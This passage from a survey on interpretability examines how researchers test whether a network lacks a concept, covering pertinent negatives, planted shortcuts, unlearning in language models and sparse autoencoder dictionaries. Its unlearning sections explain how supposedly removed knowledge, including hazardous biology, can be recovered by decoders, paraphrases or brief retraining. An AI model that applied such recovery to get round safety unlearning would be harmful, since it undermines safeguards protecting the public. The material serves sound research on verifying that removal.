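Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their definition requires that a concept can be added to a picture without changing anything else, which is impossible in a photograph because a new snout has to cover something. Attribution scores are noisy, so a negative score does not guarantee an encoded absence. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for training in the two-class lesion test, and this computation grows with the number of classes. Their main analysis treats each neuron as matching a concept, although they show how to extend the definition to combinations of neurons. In networks that keep negative activations, a neuron might signal the presence of a concept with a negative value, and searching for the lowest activation would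 then show what the neuron detects. All the experiments are on image classification.

### Explaining a negative answer

Doctors call a missing symptom that supports a diagnosis a "pertinent negative". If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, for example, the absence of chills and sputum points to flu rather than pneumonia. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks. Its method searches for the smallest addition to an input that would change the network's classification. For one handwritten 3, the addition was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the network classify it as a 5.

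If x is the picture and δ the addition, the method looks for the δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term, f, is the score of the original answer minus the highest score of any other answer. It stops falling once the new answer leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition faint and limit it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce real digits. It reproduces unrealistic ones badly, so the last term discourages additions that would not look like handwriting. The constants c, β and γ balance the terms.

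A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the picture counts in favour of the classifier's answer. This differs from a feature with a negative attribution score, which is in the picture and counts against the answer. For example, an attribution method may give a negative score to a small stray curve that makes a 4 look less like a 4.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that rates the fraud risk of a company's invoices. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases. One invoice was low-risk although the company spent unusually heavily with the vendor, and the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not in a high-risk country. The experts' approval shows that the explanations are plausible. Adding the pertinent negatives always changed the network's answer, which is some evidence that the explanations are also faithful,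 but the search accepts only additions that change the answer.

The method requires a clear definition of which pixel values count as empty. In a picture of a digit, black means there is no ink. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a photograph can have meaning, as on a dog's nose, so it is unclear whether a network is using the black pixels or the absence of something else. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating a colour picture's most common pixel value as empty, but that value may come from a large sky or lawn, which is not empty either.

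The label "no tumor" on a brain scan is also hard to explain, because a tumor could have appeared almost anywhere. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that a general definition of explanation still applies. Roughly, an explanation is a smallest set of pixel values that makes the label very likely whatever the rest of the picture contains, and some of those pixels must belong to a group that would change the label if altered.

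If applied carelessly, this definition lets a single pixel explain why a scan shows no tumor. Tumors are so rare in the general population that nearly every scan with that pixel value gets the label "no tumor", and changing the pixel together with others could produce a tumor. Chockler and Halpern therefore calculate the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspected of having a tumor, and require near certainty. The explanation then has to cover every likely tumor site. If doctors know how small a tumor can be, the explanation can use spaced healthy pixels, as long as the gaps between them are smaller than the smallest tumor.

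According to Chockler and Halpern, existing tools could not produce such explanations because they rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones, but on a healthy scan every pixel matters equally. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) present a tool called nito, which works out a template in advance from the classifier and its dataset and lays it over each new scan, so it doesn't need to rank the scan's pixels. They tried it on several medical datasets.

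The same three researchers and two others later argued, in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), that explanations based on masking parts of a picture are less informative when the classifier has found nothing. They instead edit the scan until the classifier reports a tumor. Their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as a tumor and identifies the pixels responsible for that label. It then shifts a small rectangle of the healthy-looking scan towards those pixel values, step by step, and tries larger rectangles if the label does not change. With a cap on how far the edited picture could differ from the original, the method changed the label of 85% of 560 brain images and 67% of 277 skin images.

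Some of those brain images did contain a tumor that the classifier had missed. A doctor could select the region with the tumor and see how it would have to look for the classifier to report it. This comes closer to showing a gap in the classifier's abilities, but it does not show whether the classifier lacks the concept of such a tumor or has the concept and narrowly failed to apply it. The method also takes its pixel values from pictures that the classifier labels as diseased, so it cannot use examples of a kind of tumor that the classifier never recognises. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the edited images useful.

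### Shortcuts planted on purpose

A doctor or engineer who uses explanations to check a classifier may not know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They ask whether explanations would alert her.

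To find out, they trained their own networks to judge the age of a child's bones from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. They planted a shortcut in the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to pictures from other classes. The network counted as relying on it if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the planted class. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three signals.

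Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods on these networks. They scored the similarity between explanations from 0 to 1, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. When the researchers already knew about the tag and examined hand X-rays that contained it, the methods did fairly well, with explanations scoring 0.65 to 0.81 in similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

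But the engineer might look only at X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing explanations of a shortcut network and a normal network on such pictures. For one method, Guided Backprop, the similarity was 0.75 on the hand X-rays, so she would have little reason for suspicion. For the other three methods, the explanations differed more, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers still count this as a failure to detect the shortcut. That seems fair, because the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and explanations of two normal networks might also differ.

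The methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On pictures of dogs with a tag added, explanations were compared with an ideal explanation that highlighted only the tag. Their similarity to it was 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on it. With the simplest method, which uses the slope of the output at each pixel, the normal network scored higher than the shortcut network, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the network used it. The theorem on attribution would allow this error for Integrated Gradients, one of the four methods.

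Another method, TCAV, measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user illustrates with examples. When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled to detect the blur. It was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the shortcut networks and the normal ones, so the engineer would have had to think of testing for the tag herself.

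Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Among participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw explanations gave the shortcut networks a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only the predictions. The explanations made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the networks. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the networks, giving them a median rating of 2.

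Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the information even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged whether each of the remaining 60 relied on the shortcut, using one explanation at a time. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

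On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was 98.7% to 100% accurate, depending on the shortcut, at telling from attribution maps whether a network used a shortcut. It was almost as accurate on pictures from unaffected classes that did not contain the shortcut, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps. On a simpler set of two-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83%. Accuracy with concept-based explanations was 57% to 74% across the two sets.

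These results fit the idea of usable information, since a trained classifier can extract information from the explanations that a person cannot. But only the imagined user did not know about the shortcut. The classifier had learned from many networks with the same shortcut, each labelled correctly. The engineer with one knee network could not train such a classifier without first guessing that the tag mattered. The test pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

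The skin-lesion networks of Hesse and colleagues, a more recent case of a planted shortcut, suggest another reason an engineer might miss the tag. If a tag makes the knee network answer "arthritis", its absence may push the network towards "healthy". On an X-ray without a tag, a standard attribution map can highlight only what is in the image, such as the bones. Non-target attribution might expose the tag, but only if some of the X-rays the engineer examines have one.

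## Language models with knowledge withheld or removed

Researchers can test whether an explanation method finds a shortcut by planting one in a classifier. To test whether a method can show that something is missing, they need a network with a gap they made themselves. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. Developers can withhold the relevant text before training, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. They do both for safety and privacy, and the resulting models also serve as test cases. Withholding gives firmer ground truth because researchers know what the model never read, whereas after unlearning they still have to show that the knowledge is gone.

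### Withholding text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove a specialised area of biology that people could misuse. The filter discarded every document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The researchers tested the models' knowledge of the area with a public set of harmless multiple-choice exam questions, each with four options.

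The exam was easy to game. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% when they saw the answers without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly in this way. They also used a second format, in which the model rated the probability of each of the four answers separately and the highest counted as its choice. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

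| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filtered, with a milder filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, so the filter had not made them worse at everything. On the withheld knowledge, their scores fell to guessing level in one format but stayed well above it in the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tricks for multiple-choice exams explain the difference. Alternatively, the second format may be less sensitive, since even the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 11 points there.

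The filtered models might also have scored low on multiple-choice questions because they were unused to the format, since the filter might have removed many exam-style documents along with the biology. To test this, the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from a general collection, after filtering those too. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, this practice should have narrowed it. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed just under 10 points. The filtered model therefore most likely scored lower because it didn't know the content.

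The filtered models lacked facts rather than concepts. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, so they could evidently understand the material.

Even perfect filtering does not guarantee that a model lacks the filtered knowledge, because it can infer some of it from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. They tested these models on the first check in each of up to 2,000 new games. The legal reply that the models ranked highest was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

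This comparison leaves out the illegal moves, where the gap was larger. Marosi and Antal also used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that answers the check in one position leaves the king attacked in the other. A model whose choice did not depend on the position would never prefer the legal move in both. The models trained on games without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% to 78% of pairs, and the ordinary models did in 93% to 97%. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the training games that the models trained without checks had learned nothing about answering one. Conversely, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that a model combining vision and language can fail to recognise a concept that both halves have learned, if the concept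 was missing from the paired data used to join them.

### Looking inside after unlearning

Unlearning starts with a model that has the knowledge and trains it further, so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but otherwise behaves as before. Some methods penalise the model for the right answers, some teach it to reply "I don't know", and some push its activations on the unwanted topic in random directions. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model retrained from the start without the data, which is the usual standard of comparison. A popular test, TOFU, uses questions about fictitious authors, so a model can have learned the answers only from the test's own training data.

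A model can stop giving an answer without losing it. A language model's output stage turns its last activations R into a score for every token, V = WR + b, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount. The probabilities do not change, so anything the model encodes along v is invisible in its answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extend this to directions that the output stage almost ignores. Under some assumptions about the noise in the activations, they prove that

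information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the tokens' scores, and μ is the average position along v for each possible answer. The lower bound on the information in R does not involve the output stage. Unlearning could therefore bring the left-hand side to zero by changing only W.

To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer of an unlearned model its own decoder, which started as a copy of the model's output stage. They trained the decoders on 80% of the supposedly forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. One question asked for the year of a party mentioned in a news article. The unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. Three of the five unlearning methods tested on news had cut the score for reproducing articles word for word from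 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but the decoders still recovered much of the wording from several layers. On the biology exam, the decoders recovered more from the model unlearned with a method called RMU than from those unlearned with other methods. RMU had looked better than its rivals on multiple-choice questions, and earlier linear probes, which are less flexible than the decoders, had found little in its layers.

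These results would be stronger if the researchers had also trained decoders on a model that never saw the data. A decoder can learn the usual form of the answers, and it may learn facts about an author from the training questions that help it answer the test questions. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a decoder's score comes from the unlearned model. The recovery of exact wording is harder to explain by what the decoder learned in training, though a decoder can also guess a common phrase.

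Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, build the comparison into their method. They use three models: the full model (which learned everything), the retrained reference, and the unlearned model. They run the test for each forgotten fact at each layer.

1. Run the full model on the question and answer, and record the log-probability it gives to the key words of the answer.
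2. Replace its activations at that layer, in the positions that predict those words, with the reference model's activations. Record the drop in log-probability, Δ_ref. A large drop means that the full model's layer held knowledge that the reference lacks. Layers with a drop of 0.05 or less are left out.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations and record the drop, Δ_unl. If the knowledge is still there, the full model's later layers can use it and the drop is small.

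The score for the fact combines the layers that remain:

score = Σ Δ_ref · clip(Δ_unl / Δ_ref, 0, 1) / Σ Δ_ref

The clip function sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models whose training they knew. A small Llama model that had missed 10% of the forgotten material scored 0.15, and one that had missed half scored 0.50. They then compared 30 models that had learned the material with 30 that had not. The score correctly ranked a pair drawn from the two groups, one model from each, about 97% of the time. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best.

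They also applied the score to 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. When they picked the best version of each method by conventional measures, only two of the eight scored above 0.77. A method that teaches the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.25. In one model unlearned this way, the score averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but was below 0.05 for every other kind of answer, including names and book titles.

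As with probes, finding knowledge is stronger evidence than failing to find it, so a low score is better evidence than a high one. An unlearned model could score high merely because it stores the answer in a form that the full model's later layers cannot read. Lee and colleagues also point out that the ratio stops at 1, so a model damaged by excessive unlearning can score the same as one that lost only the intended facts.

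Simpler comparisons of activations are less reliable. The logit lens reads each layer through the model's fixed output stage. For one answer, "historical fiction", it gave an erasure score of 0.80, whereas patching gave 0.21. CKA compares the overall pattern of activations in two models. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) used it on image classifiers after unlearning 100 of the thousand ImageNet categories. The unlearning methods seemed to work when judged by accuracy, but every unlearned classifier was closer by CKA to the original than to a retrained one.

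The result of Kim and colleagues shows that unlearning changed the inside of the classifiers less than retraining would have, but it is weak evidence about whether they still knew the 100 categories. CKA compares everything the activations encode, including whatever the network uses for the other 900. When Lee and colleagues tried CKA on their language models, it ranked pairs from the two groups correctly only 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

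### Matching the reference on the wrong questions

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained reference can also mislead if researchers test only familiar wordings. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small language models, using different random seeds to get 45 cases. In each case, the model learned some facts to be forgotten later and others to be kept. The researchers trained a reference model the same way, but without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 unlearned models.

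An unlearned model usually passes if its output probabilities are close to the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the models that passed and tested them on paraphrases that no training had used. On average, the models' loss was 2.82 nats (natural-logarithm units) lower on the forgotten facts than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. The models had stopped giving the answer to the question as originally worded, but much of the knowledge could still be recovered by rewording it.

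Methods that train on a set of phrasings mostly suppress the answers to those phrasings, and between 77% and 87% of the models they produced failed the paraphrase test. Methods that edit the weights more directly generalised better across wordings but damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was supposed to keep.

Most developers cannot retrain a large model each time they remove something, so Yang and Yeung asked whether removal could be certified without a retrained model as a reference. Their first attempt set fixed limits on the damage to other knowledge and on how closely a model returned to its earlier state after relearning the facts. Almost no unlearned model met all the limits, but the limits were at fault, since the retrained reference met them all in only one case out of 45.

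Their second attempt worked better. It measures how much a model's loss on each forgotten fact has changed since before the model learned any of the invented facts, and compares this with the change for similar facts it never learned. The model fails if the change is significantly lower for the forgotten facts. This test rejected the model that still had all the facts in all 45 cases, and accepted the reference in 44.

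An early version of the same test could not have rejected anything. It ranked four forgotten facts against four comparison facts, and there are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight ranks belong to the forgotten ones. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/70. With m forgotten facts, n comparison facts, K models to check at once and a significance level of α, the test can reject a model only if

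C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. For 20 models at the 5% level, the right-hand side is 400. The early version passed all 820 models, whatever they knew. With 16 comparison facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 of the 820. Nothing about the models had changed.

Passing the improved test does not prove that a model lacks the facts. Only 28% of the models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as two retrained references typically are to each other. A model that has all the facts can also pass after a simple change. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from such a model's scores for the tokens in the forbidden answers. It passed this test in 28 cases, and in 12 it passed every check that only runs the model without retraining it.

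On TOFU the test failed in the opposite direction and rejected every unlearned model. The retrained reference can partly predict the answers from the style of the other biographies, so its loss is about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten facts, compared with around 8 on the comparison facts. No model could therefore be expected to do as badly on the forgotten facts as on the comparison facts. Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit. Under their assumptions, a developer without the reference can reliably identify a properly unlearned model only by inferring from something observable how well the reference would do. This may be impossible when the remaining text implies the forgotten facts, as ordinary chess games imply a good deal about how to answer a check.

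Lee and colleagues found that patching without the reference ranks unlearned models in almost the same order as patching with it (a correlation of 0.994). A developer could use the ranking made without the reference to choose between methods, but not to determine whether the best one had removed the knowledge.

### Relearning as evidence

Many researchers test unlearning by retraining the model on a little of the forgotten material. In the study by Reisizadeh and colleagues, 75 training steps on a small part of that material brought one news model's word-for-word score from 0.3 back up to 41.5. A natural inference is that the model still had the knowledge, because it could not have learned so much so quickly.

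Marosi and Antal's study, published in November 2026, gives a reason for caution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered out 97% of the documents in the programming language Rust. They then continued its training on unfiltered text, and did the same with a second model that had been trained on unfiltered text from the start. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 212 tasks before this further training and again afterward.

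| | Programs that compiled before | After 500 million more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rust filtered out at first | 17.6% | 37.4% |
| Never filtered | 44.7% | 41.1% |

The gap shrank from 27 points to less than 4. The remaining gap and the slight fall in the second row are both within the margin of error. Rust made up about 0.2% of the text, so the filtered model had caught up after reading roughly a million tokens of Rust. On a test of predicting Rust terms, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the training that the other model had needed to reach the same level from scratch. If fast relearning shows that a model already had the knowledge, then the filtered model must have already known Rust.

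The model did know a little Rust, because the filter had let through about 259,000 tokens of it. If we count these, the model needed 28% as much Rust as its counterpart to close half the gap, which is a much smaller saving. This result also comes from a single run. However, Marosi and Antal trained 12 smaller models, each without any documents labelled as belonging to one subject (astronomy, Rust or Chinese). Eleven of them closed half the gap with between 1.9% and 7.5% of the subject's usual text, so leftover documents are unlikely to explain the whole saving.

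Most of the head start seems to come from related knowledge. A model trained on other programming languages already has much of what it needs for Rust. In chess, Marosi and Antal compared the real replies to check with an artificial rule that scrambled the labels of the moves. Untrained models learned both equally fast. Models that had trained on everything except replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so their earlier training had prepared them for the real rule in particular.

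Relearning speed can still be informative if the model is compared with one that never had the skill, rather than with one starting from scratch. Marosi and Antal removed the skill of answering checks from chess models, then trained these models and others that had never learned it, starting from the same level of performance. The models that had never learned it needed 5 to 20 times as much data. The ratio was 4 to 11 for a rule of chemical notation, but 0.8 to 2.7 for subject–verb agreement in English, so speed alone would often not distinguish a model that had lost the agreement skill from one that never had it.

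Training on unrelated data gives a cleaner test because it cannot teach the missing skill. In one experiment, chess models that had unlearned replies to check through gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, resumed training on data without any such replies. Within 12 steps, they assigned 81% to 91% of the relevant probability to legal escapes, while models that had never learned the skill moved by less than 3 points. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same contrast in their biology models. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid safeguards added after the original training, but it did not change the scores of models trained on filtered data.

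The gap in the filtered biology models also largely remained after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of the withheld kind of text. The Rust result was different, but that model received far more additional training relative to its earlier training. Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens was about 0.055% of the biology models' earlier training text, whereas the Rust model trained on up to 13% more. The biology result shows that the gap survives a moderate effort to close it, though longer training might still close it.

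### The comparisons a claim of absence needs

To show credibly that a language model lacks some knowledge, researchers need to compare it with at least two other models. The first is a positive control that has the knowledge, and the test must detect the knowledge there. The second should be as similar as possible to the model under test but never trained on the relevant text. Decoders and paraphrased questions should recover no more from the model under test than from this second model, and the model under test should not learn the material faster when both start from the same level. If training on unrelated data brings the knowledge back, the claim that the model lacked it is false.

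One reference model is not enough for fine distinctions. When Yang and Yeung retrained theirs, the loss on individual facts shifted by 0.8 to 2.9 nats between runs, depending on the model family. Reference models are also expensive. The compute contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000, and today's leading models are far larger. A developer who cannot afford a reference model can still show that knowledge remains, because a successful decoder or patch needs only controls for guessing. To show that the knowledge is gone, the developer would have to estimate how a model that never had it would perform.

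## Searches that find nothing in ordinary models

Most models that people want to examine have no deliberate gap and no retrained copy to compare them with. If a researcher uses a probe or the feature dictionary of a sparse autoencoder to search such a model for a concept and finds nothing, they have to judge whether the model lacks the concept.

### How a feature dictionary is made

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer and computes a strength for each of its features:

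fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, but researchers hope that when a description uses few features, people will be able to name them, and often they can.

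In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to brain science.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding features for only about 60% of London boroughs in its largest dictionary, although the model could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five features that responded most strongly at the last token. The model then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. A concept would have counted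 as missing if its feature ranked below the top five or received a vague description, so the 60% figure depends on the search method as well as the dictionary.

If we treat 60% as the search's sensitivity and assume a 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing lowers the probability that a similar concept is present only from 50% to about 30%.

### Why a concept can be missing from the dictionary

Many concepts lack features because they are rare. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that common ones were much more likely to have features. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of working features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which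 left roughly 12 million working ones. For the same chance of having a feature, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary about 80 times as large.

A rare concept may be missing from a dictionary because it appeared too seldom in the dictionary's training text, or because it appeared too seldom in the model's for the model to form a separate representation of it. The two texts were very similar, so it is unclear which explanation applies. A model can also represent a concept by combining other features. In the paper's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

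Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts, but they also split common ones into several features. The smallest of the three dictionaries had one San Francisco feature, which split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Someone who wanted one feature for all mentions of the city might find it in the smallest dictionary but not in the largest.

In a related problem, called absorption, a general feature is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a layer represents "London borough" with a direction p of length 1, and adds a perpendicular direction c, also of length 1, when the borough is Camden. If the penalty is λ times the total strength of the active features, a dictionary with one feature along p and one along c describes Camden using both, at a penalty of 2λ. If the second feature points along (p + c)/√2 instead, it can describe Camden by itself with a strength of √2,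 at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "London borough" feature is then inactive whenever the text mentions Camden, although the model still represents Camden as a borough.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when some other feature is. A feature along c would violate this, because it would never be active without the borough feature. Splitting and absorption therefore follow from the training objective and are not evidence that a network lacks the broader concept. The proof concerns ideal dictionaries. Real ones satisfied Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but increasingly violated them on less similar data.

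Other concepts end up in the reconstruction error. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Suppose a concept adds strength a along its own direction, and a feature points in exactly that direction. If we ignore the other features, training sets the feature's strength f to minimise (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. A concept weaker than λ/2 therefore goes entirely into the error, however much the network relies on it.

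Sometimes a search finds nothing because the search texts do not elicit the concept. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested whether single features could identify known categories, such as a city's country or continent. It used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from two models that turn text into lists of numbers. At every dictionary size, single features failed to detect the continent reliably unless the researchers elicited it. A model may have learned that Nairobi is in Africa and still represent "Africa" only weakly when it is given the city's name.

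### Concepts with the wrong shape for the dictionary

Enlarging a dictionary will not help if its design cannot represent the concept. In the basic design above (ReLU), a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, where wᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive. In JumpReLU dictionaries, a feature must also reach a minimum strength, but the boundary is still flat. TopK dictionaries keep only the k strongest features on each input. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which concepts suit each design and introduces another, SpaDE, whose features respond to points near a learned example.

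| Design | Concepts it suits | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest | Those that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Those that differ in direction and vary in equally many ways | Those that vary in more than k independent ways |
| SpaDE | Those that form separate clusters | Those that lie too close together |

The first test of this used artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. Each feature received an F1 score, which combines how often the concept is present when the feature is active with the share of the concept's cases in which the feature is active. A perfect score is 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but neither exceeded 0.5 on one that needed a curved boundary. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

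In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions, whereas the other designs adapted to each cluster. Hindupur and colleagues saw similar differences with real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE feature for each part of speech had a perfect score, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In an image model, SpaDE's best features had perfect scores for a few of ten classes, including French horns and gas pumps. All these concepts were mutually exclusive, unlike most concepts in ordinary text.

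Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the days of the week form a loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Temperatures, colours and years also lie on smooth shapes. The model uses these shapes, since moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" gradually changed its answers.

Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of five designs on this model and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the few that should be enough to span such a simple shape, because each feature covered only a piece of the curve. Some of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who inspects a feature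 that responds to 1947, 1957 and 1967 may not recognise it as part of a representation of time.

The pieces can sometimes be put back together by grouping features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped those that tend to activate together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one activates. They recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a scale of uncertainty in scientific measurements that they had not been looking for. They describe the method as a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

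### Finding unknown concepts and testing for known ones

A dictionary can miss a concept in many ways, so it seems a poor tool for testing whether a model has one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are the wrong tool for such tests and are most useful when researchers cannot name the concept in advance, for example when they want to know what makes people click on a headline.

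Peng and colleagues draw their evidence on known concepts largely from two evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using dictionary features from Google's Gemma-2-9B model did no better than classifiers using its activations directly, even with few examples or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods beat the dictionary, including asking a language model whether the concept was in the text. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier using the activations directly has more information.

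This is a good argument for training a probe instead when the claim is that a model lacks a particular concept. However, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that newer studies have had more success using dictionaries with known concepts, especially when cost matters.

The instability of sparse autoencoders also weakens the case for discovery. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues that two training runs on the same data are likely to produce different dictionaries. It also proves that even with the same dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while switching on different features. The paper's redesigned autoencoder is more stable. Bhalla and colleagues offer the milder interpretation that a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. Under either interpretation, a concept missing from one run may turn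 up in the next.

A dictionary misses unknown concepts for the same reasons that it misses known ones, but nobody can notice that the unknown ones are missing. Templeton and colleagues could tell that boroughs were missing from their dictionary only because they had a list of boroughs to check against. This matters most to an auditor who wants to rule out every dangerous concept, including those nobody has named. The auditor cannot train a probe for an unnamed concept and has to rely on the dictionary, so finding nothing alarming in it is only weak evidence that the model has no dangerous concepts. Peng and colleagues' argument supports using dictionaries to find concepts, which does not require the dictionary to be complete.

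### Low scores in a chess network

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero with linear probes instead of a dictionary, using a penalty on the size of the probes' weights that forced most of them to zero. The concepts that scored low or near zero were disproportionately about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

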